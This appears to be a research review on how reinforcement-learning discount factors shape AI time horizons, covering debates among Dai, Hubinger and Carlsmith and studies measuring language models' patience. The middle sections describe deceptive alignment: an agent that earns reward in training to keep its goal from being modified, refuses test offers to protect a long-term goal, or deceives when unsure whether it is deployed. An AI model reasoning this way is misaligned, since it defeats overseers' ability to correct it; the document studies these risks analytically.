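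| Weight on outcomes after the episode | 5 kg after 100 steps | 5 kg after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | Takes the 1 kg | Takes the 1 kg |
| Discounted at γ = 0.99, as before | Waits (5 kg counts as 1.8 kg) | Takes the 1 kg (5 kg counts as 0.25 kg) |
| Full weight | Waits | Waits |

If training included these offers, it would penalize waiting, because only the 1 kilogram arrives in time to count. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a math problem. If it wants the problem solved eventually, it might spend them writing a letter that urges the world to solve it within the next century. The model would get no reward, and training would make such letters less likely. But if the model solves the problem, its reward does not show whether it would still care about the problem after the five minutes were up.

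### Dai and Hubinger on far-sightedness

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) describes an AI system that answers questions and learns from a random sample of them. In the comments, Dai and Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, discussed whether such a system could come to care about its errors on future questions as well as the current one.

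Dai first thought that gradient descent would prevent this. Gradient descent makes many small changes to a network's weights, each of which reduces the error on the current data, so it should steer the system away from accepting a larger error now in exchange for smaller errors later.

Hubinger replied that far-sighted agents could still emerge. Developers might reward far-sightedness by adding outer-loop selection, such as population-based training. Even without such selection, far-sighted agents might be simpler or more natural than short-sighted ones, and therefore easier to find through training.

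Dai doubted this because a network would probably have parameters that control how far-sighted it is, such as an internal discount rate or planning horizon. If concern for later episodes reduces reward in the current one, a slightly less far-sighted agent gets slightly more reward, so gradient descent would keep adjusting those parameters until the agent cared only about the current episode.

Hubinger objected that reinforcement learning relies on a strict boundary between episodes, and the agent isn't supposed to optimize past it at all. γ applies between steps within an episode, not between episodes. In the real world the boundary is messy, because actions in one episode can affect the next. Hubinger thought the natural way for an agent to generalize would be to keep using something like its discount factor past the artificial boundary.

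Dai had been thinking mainly of systems that answer one question at a time and so have no steps to discount. To be far-sighted, such a system would need a separate discount between episodes, which gradient descent should remove. For agents that act over many steps, Dai asked why developers couldn't also set the per-step discount factor to zero. Dai later added that a trained system's goals can differ from its training objective in so many ways that looking for a general solution is probably better than blocking each one.

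### When training would reduce far-sightedness

Dai's argument works only if training includes choices where concern for later outcomes reduces reward. Suppose the greenhouse agent can prune its plants, which reduces this week's harvest by 1 kilogram of tomatoes and increases next week's by 10. Let w be the weight the agent gives to next week's tomatoes. Pruning is worthwhile to the agent if 10w is greater than 1. The simulator resets before next week, so pruning only reduces reward, and training pushes w down. If the simulator doesn't allow pruning or any similar choice, w has no effect on reward and training doesn't change it.

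Even when pruning is possible, the training pressure to reduce w can be weak. Suppose the agent's choices are slightly random, and it prunes with probability 1/(1 + e^(1−10w)). At w = 0.1, it prunes half the time, and expected reward rises at a rate of 2.5 kilograms per unit reduction in w. At w = 1, it prunes 99.99% of the time, and the rate is about 2,000 times lower. An agent that cares strongly about next week would still almost always prune if it cared slightly less, so the gradient toward a lower w is small.

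The network must also have something like an adjustable w. Carlsmith asks whether a tiny change to the connections in a man's brain could make him devoted to the very long term, when he had mostly wanted to spend time with his family in the near future. That seems unlikely, because his beliefs, habits and patterns of attention would have to change too. Carlsmith uses this example to question whether training could easily lengthen a goal's time horizon, but it also casts doubt on Dai's assumption that training could smoothly shorten one.

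In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimizing reward within each episode. This supports Dai's claim about what training rewards, but it doesn't settle what the agent values, because all three agents in the table could have earned the maximum reward in training.

Developers can add the missing choices to training. Carlsmith suggests offering an agent that wants gold coins the chance to give up coins in this episode for more coins later, and penalizing it if it accepts. This is most promising before the agent understands that it is in training. After that, an agent with a long-term goal might refuse the offer so that training doesn't change its goal.

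### What would carry past the boundary

If Hubinger is right that an agent would keep applying its discount factor, the agent would care about what happens after the episode but might still be short-sighted. With γ = 0.99 and ten-minute steps, an outcome retains 24% of its weight if it is one day away and 0.004% if it is one week away. The agent would have little interest in anything a year away, except resources that grow fast enough to outpace the discount.

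The same generalization would have very different results at γ = 1. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) notes that developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of an episode, so every action in the episode gets the same return. This means there is no discounting within the episode, and an agent that extended this beyond the episode would not discount the future at all.

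An agent's training may already account for rewards past the end of an episode. When developers bootstrap at a time limit, as Pardo and colleagues did, the critic learns to include discounted rewards from beyond that limit in its estimates. Hubinger predicted that an agent would similarly keep discounting past the end of the episode on its own.

The agent's unit of time is also unclear. Carlsmith distinguishes calendar time from "model time", which might be measured in simulated steps, tokens or mouse clicks. An assistant that learned to finish tasks within 100 clicks could take a minute or a month, depending on how long it waited between clicks. Similarly, if a model discounted per token, a week of silence from the user would not reduce the value it placed on later outcomes. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode more likely, because training defines the incentivized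 episode in calendar time, while the agent may measure time differently.

Setting γ to 0, as Dai suggests, would leave no within-episode discount for the agent to extend. An agent that generalized this objective exactly would care only about its immediate reward. But training at γ = 0 effectively makes each action its own episode, and if far-sighted agents are simpler, training could still produce one that looks beyond the current action. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and says that the training alone is not enough to produce the cognition.

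Training at γ = 0 also has a practical drawback. The agent needs something like an overseer's approval to learn far-sighted behavior, and developers who supply that approval are again training the agent to choose actions for their long-term effects.

### Goals without an end date

Hubinger suggests that far-sighted agents may be simpler. For example, "grow as many tomatoes as possible" is a shorter instruction than "grow as many tomatoes as possible before midnight on Sunday". If training favors simple goals among those that earn the same reward, it may favor the goal without a deadline.

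Carlsmith similarly argues that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that learns to solve the math problem it is given may want the problem solved, and it would take extra work to make it indifferent to what happens after five minutes. An agent might also learn to want gold coins over all time because, early in training, it doesn't know that other episodes exist, so the limited and unlimited goals lead to the same behavior.

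The argument from simplicity is less useful for predicting how long a limited goal would last. In *Is scheming more likely in models trained to have long-term goals?* (2023), Carlsmith doubts that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month". Likewise, a discount factor of 0.9 is no more complicated than one of 0.999. Simplicity might favor an agent that doesn't discount at all over one that does, but it gives little reason to expect a gradual drift from short horizons to long ones.

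A goal can also be short-term without containing a deadline. Carlsmith's example is a model that wants its answer to be honest and doesn't care what the answer leads to. The greenhouse agent could similarly want to keep the temperature at 22 degrees, acting on each reading as it comes. Whether the simplest goal is long-term therefore depends on whether the agent cares about outcomes in the world or properties of its own actions.

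An agent could also acquire long-term goals through imitation. A language model learns from text by people who save for retirement, build companies and plan for their grandchildren. If a user asks it how a particular business leader would run a company, a good imitation will include that person's long-term ambitions. The model learned these ambitions from the text, so the discount factor in later reinforcement learning did not create them.

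Such an imitation might last only as long as the prompt that produced it. The same model can imitate a gambler in the next conversation, so far-sighted text is weak evidence of a stable far-sighted goal. But fine-tuning could make one character much more permanent, and it would reduce that character's concern for the future only if the concern lowered the reward.

### When concern for the future earns more now

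Dai assumed that concern for later episodes would reduce reward in the current one. Hubinger has also described a situation where such concern would increase it. Suppose training rewards the greenhouse agent for its total harvest, but the agent has learned to want only cherry tomatoes. It can grow either 6 kilograms of cherry tomatoes alone or a mixed crop of 10 kilograms that includes 4 kilograms of cherry tomatoes. If it cares only about this week, it grows only cherry tomatoes and gets a reward of 6.

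Now suppose the agent understands that a low reward will lead training to change its goal. It expects to grow another 20 kilograms of cherry tomatoes later if it keeps the goal, and none otherwise. With weight w on later harvests, the mixed crop is worth 4 + 20w to the agent, and the cherry tomatoes alone are worth 6. If w is greater than 0.1, the agent grows the mixed crop and gets a reward of 10. Training favors a high w here, whereas it favored a low one in the pruning example.

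An agent like this is deceptively aligned, meaning it behaves as its developers want during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. The argument doesn't require the agent to start with a long-term goal, because training could create one by increasing w.

Carlsmith questions whether gradient descent, which follows the effects of very small changes, could find this solution. If the agent always picks the crop it values more, raising w from 0 to 0.05 doesn't change its choice or its reward, so training doesn't push w any higher. It might also be easier for training to make the agent want the total harvest. Still, Carlsmith doesn't rule the route out, because people have wrongly thought that eyes could not evolve through small improvements, and because a network has so many parameters that intuitions about which changes are possible may be unreliable.

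The route is easier if the network already has a weak long-term drive among many others. Once that drive leads to behavior that earns reward, training can gradually strengthen it.

Carlsmith points out that a long-term goal could also take effort away from the task, because a scheming agent has to work out how good performance serves that goal and keep checking for chances to act on it. Redwood Research adds that any reasoning about when to stop seeking reward would go unused in training and might gradually disappear. The agent could then end up wanting reward or influence for their own sake, without the long-term goal that originally made them useful.

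### Acting for the future without valuing it

An agent can also appear far-sighted because it doesn't know what time it is. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers agents with a "time discount rate of zero", meaning γ = 0. (In economics, a discount rate of zero means the opposite, that future outcomes keep their full value.) In its example, pressing a button gives the agent a reward of 1 now, but −10 at every time step after 1,000.

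If the agent knows it is at step 5, it presses the button, because it doesn't care about step 1,001. If it has no clock, it may already be past step 1,000, and then the penalty applies to its current reward. If the probability of this is p, pressing has an expected reward of 1 − 10p, so the agent leaves the button alone when p is greater than 10%.

Suppose the task lasts N steps and the agent considers each equally likely to be the current one. Then p = (N − 1,000)/N, which is greater than 10% if N is at least 1,112. In a task that long, the agent never presses the button, even during the first 1,000 steps, when pressing it would not reduce its current reward. An observer might conclude that the agent was making sacrifices for the future, although it gives the future no weight.

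Training at γ = 0 would not correct this. Without a clock, the policy must press with the same probability at every step. Pressing changes the immediate reward by +1 up to step 1,000 and by −9 after that, so the average update favors not pressing under the same condition, when p is above 10%. If the agent could see a clock, training would teach it to press until step 1,000 and then stop.

The essay also describes a simpler button, which adds 1 to the reward in this episode and subtracts 10 from the reward in the next. An agent might reason that its nearly identical predecessor probably made the same choice, so it should expect a total of −9 if it presses and 0 if it doesn't. It would then refrain. This reasoning treats the agent's choice as evidence about a choice that has already happened. Ordinary policy-gradient training discourages this reasoning, because pressing earns 1 more whatever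 the predecessor did, as defecting did in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

Uncertainty about time could matter outside such puzzles. A model that doesn't know whether it is in training or deployment might behave deceptively just in case, because it would gain much more from being deployed than it would lose by deceiving.

### Habits in place of a discount

All these arguments depend on the agent's goals resembling its training objective. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that reward mainly strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a can, training strengthens its ability to recognize trash and its tendency to pick it up. The robot may come to care about putting trash away without caring about the reward, because thinking about reward played no part in what it did.

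The argument in Turner's essay extends to discount rates, though the essay doesn't discuss them. On this view, γ affects how strongly a reward reinforces earlier actions, so a low γ could stop the robot from learning long errands. But a robot that does learn to want a clean room has no obvious reason to care less about the room being clean next week than about it being clean today.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest return, and that policy's choices would have to be consistent with γ wherever γ affects which choice is best. Turner objects that these guarantees assume far more exploration than real agents carry out. If they applied to people, anyone who would find a drug extremely rewarding would end up crossing the world to take it, even if they had never tried it. Real learners can miss such rewards, and may avoid them because of goals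 they already have.

The Sokoban network's habit of taking short routes fits Turner's account. The agents that moved between patches of food may fit it too, but their timing matched γ closely. So even if γ only shapes habits, it can shape them precisely in familiar situations.

The argument may be less reliable for language models. Turner assumed that an agent learns to do useful things before it has any concept of reward, but language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Partly for this reason, Turner now considers agents that pursue reward more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce them spontaneously.

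### Agents that pursue reward

If an agent did pursue reward, γ could become part of its goal. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical "return-on-the-action seeker", which tries to maximize the discounted return from its current action. This would be the clearest case of an agent adopting the training discount factor. At γ = 0.99, it would choose a reward of 1 now over one of 10 after 300 steps, even in a situation it had never seen. Unlike an ordinary policy network, it would also have a reason to act differently if it learned that developers had changed γ after training.

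If an agent wanted reward over the whole episode, its planning horizon would depend less on γ and more on how long it thought the episode was. Redwood Research points out that taking over the world is not a useful way to get reward if the agent is graded after one short task. It could help if the agent believed that its entire deployment was a single episode.

Recent experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe their grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one style of code and that users or developers preferred another, and the other copy's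 documents implied the reverse. Later versions sided more with the grader. In a toy mathematical model from *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, which could explain this result.

These results don't show how far ahead the models' concerns extend, because Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking deliberately includes two kinds of model. One wants the grader's approval for its own sake and need not care about anything after the grade. The other seeks approval to avoid modification or gain influence, so it cares about what comes later.

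A similar experiment could test the horizon directly. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by members of the same team, explains that testing a model that responds to oversight requires changing what the model believes about that oversight. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders count only results within an hour, and another copy that they count results within a month. If the second copy planned further ahead, its horizon would depend on its beliefs about grading, and that horizon could change after training while γ stayed the same.

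### Longer episodes and reflection

Longer episodes extend the period over which training can penalize a short-sighted choice, but they don't reward concern for the distant future. In Carlsmith's example of month-long episodes, a model that sacrificed reward within the month to improve distant galaxies in the year five trillion would do worse in training, just as it would with five-minute episodes. But Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes make goals beyond the episode more likely, because the model practices thinking about long-term consequences and could use those skills to pursue a longer-term goal.

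Developers may also want models to have long-term goals. A company that wants a model to maximize next year's profit can't wait a year to score each action, so it might reward actions that seem likely to be profitable, which is similar to the approval that Ngo discussed. Carlsmith warns that such judgments may not distinguish well between long-term goals. An evaluator might correctly predict that a plan will make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it does to other people, so training could reinforce a goal that ignores the harm.

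An agent's goals may change again if it reflects on them. Carlsmith describes a model that begins with various impulses related to gold coins, then decides it really wants as many coins as possible over all time. Similarly, evolution could not have selected for concern about events a trillion years away, yet some people who think hard about ethics try to influence them.

Redwood Research expects long-term goals to have an advantage in this process. An agent with even a weak long-term goal has a reason to make sure the goal survives, while an agent that wants only its current reward has little reason to preserve that desire. Carlsmith is less inclined to generalize from the human example. Many reflective people still choose short-term goals, and an AI system might do difficult work without examining its goals in this way.

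## What time preferences do language models show, and where do they come from?

Researchers can ask a language model whether it would take money now or more money later. The answers depend heavily on the test and the prompt. The training discount factor is unlikely to explain them, because most developers train language models at γ = 1.

### Discounting over tokens and turns

Language models often get a single reward at the end of an answer. With a per-token discount factor γ of 0.99, a common value in robotics, a reward of 1 for a correct 4,096-token answer would be worth about 10⁻¹⁸ at the first token. With γ = 1, the reward keeps its full value at any answer length.

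The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1 and that developers rarely try other values. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) trains an open reasoning model with both γ and λ set to 1, which also removes discounting from the actor's update.

Agents that use tools work in turns. In each turn, the model writes text, possibly thousands of tokens, then receives a result, such as the output of a program. Developers can apply γ once per turn and leave the tokens within a turn undiscounted. *EPO* (2025) keeps γ at 1 even for tasks with many turns, but some projects use lower values.

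In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025), a model solved math problems using code in at most three turns. Average accuracy on two tests was 45.4% with a discount factor (γ) of 0.5, 45.1% with 0.7, 46.9% with 0.9 and 46.2% with 1. The evidence for preferring 0.9 is weak because these differences are small and, in a separate comparison, adding a discount to turn-by-turn rewards without any other change lowered accuracy from 46.2% to 45.3%.

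*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used a much lower discount factor, γ = 0.4, to train a model that writes programs for graphics chips and improves them over several turns. At this setting, 40% of a program's score counts toward the turn before it, and 6% toward the turn three before it, giving an effective horizon of only 1.7 turns. Models trained this way made weaker first attempts than some alternatives but improved the most over eight turns. Every turn also earned its own score, so the model could learn to improve a program without looking far ahead, much as a robot can hop indefinitely by avoiding the next fall.

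*GROW* (2026) trains agents that see and act in open-ended environments. It includes a comparison run using PPO with a discount of 0.995 per interaction step.

| Project | What γ counts | γ | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | Tokens | 1 | Unlimited |
| *EPO* | Turns | 1 | Unlimited |
| *GROW*, PPO comparison | Interaction steps | 0.995 | 200 steps |
| Ding and colleagues | Turns | 0.9 | 10 turns |
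| Baronio and colleagues | Turns | 0.4 | 1.7 turns |

These are published research projects, and the largest AI companies may use other values for their commercial models.

### Discounting makes reasoning shorter

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and long reasoning is slow and expensive. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) lowers γ to shorten this reasoning. It multiplies the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. It doesn't discount the final answer or its formatting, because doing so sometimes made the model drop required tags or shorten the answer.

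For γ close to 1, the discounted value of a policy is roughly

p · (1 − (1−γ)(L − 1))

where p is the chance of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct ones. If γ is close enough to 1, differences in p dominate, and L only decides between policies that are equally accurate. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell optimal policy therefore has the highest accuracy available and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers.

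How close γ must be to 1 depends on the problem. Suppose a model can reason for 100 tokens and be right 80% of the time, or for 500 tokens and be right 90% of the time. The longer reasoning has the higher discounted value only if γ is above about 0.9997. At γ = 0.999, training would favor the shorter, less accurate reasoning.

In the experiments, discounting cut Qwen2.5 7B's average answer on grade-school math problems from 218 to 170 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 91%. Phi-4's average answer on a harder competition test fell from 1,264 to 800 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 14% to 19%. On a set of olympiad problems, Phi-4's accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The reported results include only discount factors that matched undiscounted accuracy during training. Lowering the discount factor further with a smaller model kept shortening answers but could reduce accuracy.

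A lower γ can also change how a model reasons. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applied separate discount factors to the reward for correct answers and the penalty for repetition. Lowering the discount factor for correct answers made the model switch approaches more often and quickly give up on those that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer.

Short reasoning alone is not evidence that a model discounts future rewards, even though it looks like impatience. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO training shortened answers with no discounting (γ = 1) and the advantage-estimation parameter λ below 1.

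### Tokens and months

Suppose developers train a model at γ = 0.999 per token and then ask whether it would prefer (A) $50 today or (B) $100 in a year. Answering "A" or "B" takes one token either way. If training rewarded the answer, the reward would arrive equally soon in both cases, so the discount would favor neither. γ doesn't apply to the year because the year is only part of the question's content.

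The model could still generalize from finishing its reasoning early to taking money early, but discounted training does not require it to. A model trained at γ = 1 could also learn to prefer early money if its graders gave higher rewards to answers that recommended taking it. Carlsmith distinguishes calendar time from model time, and a token discount applies to model time, while a question about savings concerns calendar time.

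### How researchers measure patience

The usual test offers a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. By varying the amounts and delays, researchers can estimate how much a delayed reward is worth to the person or model choosing. They often fit the hyperbolic formula

V = A / (1 + kt)

where A is the amount, t is the delay and V is its value today. A higher k means less patience. For example, someone who is indifferent between $31 today and $85 in a week has a k of about 0.25 per day.

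Hyperbolic discounting allows preferences to reverse as time passes, which exponential discounting with a fixed γ does not. A person with a k of 0.013 per day values $100 in 100 days at $43, so they would rather have $50 today. If both payments are a year further away, they value the $50 at $8.70 and the $100 at $14.20, so they choose the $100, but after a year they would prefer the $50. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses reversals of this kind to test language models for hyperbolic discounting.

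Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave four models a standard questionnaire with 27 such choices. They estimated k at below 0.005 per day for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people in an earlier study. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for a payment 180 days away.

| Respondent | k per day | Value today of $100 in 180 days |
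|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $69 |
| Upper limit for the models | 0.005 | $53 |
| People in the control group | 0.013 | $30 |
| People with heroin addiction | 0.025 | $18 |

The models were patient only by comparison with people. At a k of 0.0016, $100 in a year is worth $63 today. Someone who could earn 5% interest would value it at $95.

### The same model with a different k

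Rios-Sialer and colleagues then checked whether the questionnaire had measured a stable preference. They kept each question's immediate payment and delay but varied the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the model's choice flipped. For Qwen3-4B, the median k from this search was 0.018, about seven times the questionnaire's estimate and higher than the human figure. Individual questions gave values as high as 0.66. Qwen3-8B's choice flipped on only eight of the 27 questions, so the search gave no estimate for the other 19.

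Qwen3-4B chose more erratically when asked to explain itself before choosing. It took $31 today over $620 in a week, explaining that immediate money is useful. When prompted to play a person with heroin addiction, its explanations favored taking $47 immediately whether the later payment was $924 or $925, but it took the $47 only when the later payment was $924.

Reasoning seems to help in other settings. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models meet basic conditions of consistent choice, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C. Models met these conditions more often with a built-in reasoning mode than without one. The built-in mode may explain why these results differ from those for Qwen3-4B, which was only prompted to reason. But even the reasoning models showed what the researchers call a "limited representation of monetary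 depreciation", and they departed from human choices in other ways, such as almost always avoiding options with unknown odds.

### Choices with a deadline

In a second test from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the correct answer does not depend on patience. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, using 960 versions of the question. Most versions stated the time by which the outcome mattered. If that time was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time.

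The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose the $20,000 in 95% to 100% of these cases. Most of the small open models chose it less than half the time. About half the time, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model studied most closely, chose the payment that would come too late. Its choice depended almost entirely on which option came first, and swapping them changed its answer at least 94% of the time.

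The researchers think the Claude models succeeded by using a simple cutoff, because the models switched abruptly to the later payment when the deadline reached ten years. That switch is weak evidence, since the larger sum arrives at ten years and correct reasoning would produce the same switch. Their better evidence is that the smaller Claude models became sensitive to the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away.

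When the question gave no deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year payment 96% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 94% and GPT-5.4 88%, and the order of the options made little difference. Order had a large effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first. Its overall rate of 55% therefore does not show that it was almost indifferent between the payments.

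These choices can also be used to check the questionnaire's estimate of k, which was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B. At that k, the hyperbolic formula values $100,000 in ten years at about $9,900 today and $20,000 in six months at about $13,700, so it predicts that the model would take the $20,000. The model instead chose the $100,000 in 97% of cases, which fits the formula only if k is below about 0.0015. A single k therefore doesn't describe its choices over both months and years.

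### Finding and changing the preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that affect these choices. They trained probes on its activations and patched activations from one prompt into another. The methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, about half of the network, with a particularly strong effect from the attention component of layer 24.

In these layers, activations for different deadlines formed an ordered series from seconds to centuries. Over the few tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, the activations merged into two groups, one for each choice. The model therefore represented deadlines in much more detail than its answers showed. These layers also contained information about errors in a chain of reasoning, so they are not specific to time.

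The researchers then steered the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. Adding it at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 77%. The reverse pattern shifted answers toward the short term. In open-ended writing, steering moved the emphasis between urgent measures and strategy. The text got worse when the pattern was too strong.

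*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* reports a similar result for the larger Qwen3-32B. The researchers found the direction using questions about short-term and long-term options, then tested it on separate choices about money. Steering could greatly raise or lower the point at which the model was indifferent between the earlier and later payments. Moderate steering also improved a measure of planning on a travel task, which suggests the direction affects more than answers about money.

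Both experiments changed the models' choices without further training, so γ stayed the same throughout.

### Have models become more patient?

Early studies came to the opposite conclusion. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that GPT models were less patient than people. GPT-3.5 chose the earlier reward regardless of the amounts, and considered the amounts only when both rewards arrived at the same time. *LLM economicus?* (2024) tested choices involving up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model discounted more steeply than people.

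The change since then may partly reflect better models, since a model can't answer the question properly without using the amounts. But the studies also used different sums, delays and prompts. Changing the method can reverse how even a single model compares with people, as Qwen3-4B looked more patient than people on the questionnaire and less patient in the search for flips. Researchers would need to give old and new models the same test to establish a trend.

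### Human text, later training and prompts

Human writing is a plausible source of the models' discounting, because people discount roughly hyperbolically and models learn from what people write. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o's choices fit a hyperbolic curve and that more capable models came closer to one. A model that directly copied a fixed training discount would discount exponentially, or not at all if γ was 1. The hyperbolic shape doesn't prove imitation, because Sozou's work on uncertain risks shows that an agent can have good reasons to discount hyperbolically.

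Models' explanations also resemble familiar advice. Qwen3-4B mentioned inflation when it chose $31 now over $85 in a week, although inflation would hardly matter over a week. When asked to play a person with heroin addiction and explain its choices, Qwen3-8B chose the later payment in 22 of 27 questions. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today. "Delaying gratification might help me stay focused on my recovery", it wrote. Real patients in the earlier study were less willing to wait than other people, but the model seems to have drawn on stories of recovery.

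Post-training, the training a model gets after it first learns from text, can also change these choices. The original Qwen3-4B and its Instruct-2507 version are the same size but were post-trained differently. With a two-year deadline, the original chose the ten-year payment 82% of the time, while the newer version mostly chose based on the order in which the options were listed. This comparison doesn't show which part of the post-training mattered.

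Studies of other preferences show that such training can be precise. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, fine-tuned an open model to specific levels of risk aversion, and its investment choices closely matched those targets. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) also found that later training could shift attitudes to risk. In *Utility Engineering*, fine-tuning a small model on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly from 73% to 91%. Developers could presumably instill a time preference in the same way, by choosing examples that favor early or late rewards, without changing γ.

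Prompts can have a large effect on a model's time preferences without any training. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to choose between small payments a few weeks apart. They compared each model's answers when told to be future-oriented with its answers when told to be present-oriented. The test could register discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible difference was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, both reasoning models, came close to that. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

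The same two reasoning models chose later payments in the role of a finance minister and earlier ones in an imagined disaster. They also gave patient answers when told to act as an AI. None of the 12 models changed its answers when told that it was a person living in Iran, the United States or Europe. Some gave the same answer to every prompt, which could mean either that they had a firm preference or that they ignored the instructions.

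Prompts alone can therefore explain much of the variation between answers. The patterns that prompts elicit probably come from human text, and later training affects how the model uses them.

### Has anyone tested γ itself?

No published study appears to have trained language models with different discount factors and then measured their time preferences. Ayoub and colleagues varied γ but measured response length and accuracy, Ding and colleagues measured accuracy, and Baronio and colleagues measured the correctness and speed of the programs their model wrote. None of them asked the trained models to choose between earlier and later rewards.

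The test suggested earlier for simpler agents would also work for language models. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same math problems, each with a different discount factor per token (γ = 1, 0.9999 or 0.999), then use the money questions to see whether k rises as γ falls.

The researchers would also need to train another copy at γ = 1 with a small penalty for each token. Ayoub and colleagues note that this penalty works much like a discount in these tasks, because both favor short correct answers. If this copy also became less patient about money, the likely cause would be pressure to be brief, whether from a discount or a penalty. The researchers should also offer the model choices timed in tokens or turns, such as a small reward after one turn or a larger one after ten. A discount over tokens or turns seems more likely to carry over to those choices than to questions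 about next year.

### Do the answers predict what agents do?

All these money questions may measure imitation. The model never receives the $20,000 or waits ten years, so it may simply write what a person would probably say. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes the related criticism that research on AI preferences mostly asks models what they would choose without making them face the consequences. It also cites earlier work that found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions.

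That study had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that the models had similar preferences over questions and types of work. This shows that models can have regular preferences when their choices have consequences. But the study didn't test delays, so it can't settle whether a model that says it would wait for money would also wait for a better result in its own work.

The objection is strongest when a model's answers change with the order of the options or the assigned role. A k estimated from such answers does not predict even the same model's choices in another questionnaire, so there is little reason to expect it to predict what an agent does over weeks of work.

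Imitation can still affect actions. If a user asks an agent to manage savings without saying how to weigh the present against the future, the agent must choose a weighting, and it may use the same learned patterns that produced its questionnaire answers. Buchanan and Foster raise this concern about risk, arguing that a model's default attitude determines the result whenever the instructions leave the choice open. In their tests, models from different companies picked different portfolios from the same menu.

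A better test of time preference would give agents real tasks in which they can finish early with a modest result or keep working for a better one. As with simpler agents, researchers would need to vary the delay separately from the effort and the risk of failure. They could then check whether agents that say in a questionnaire that they would wait for money also keep working.
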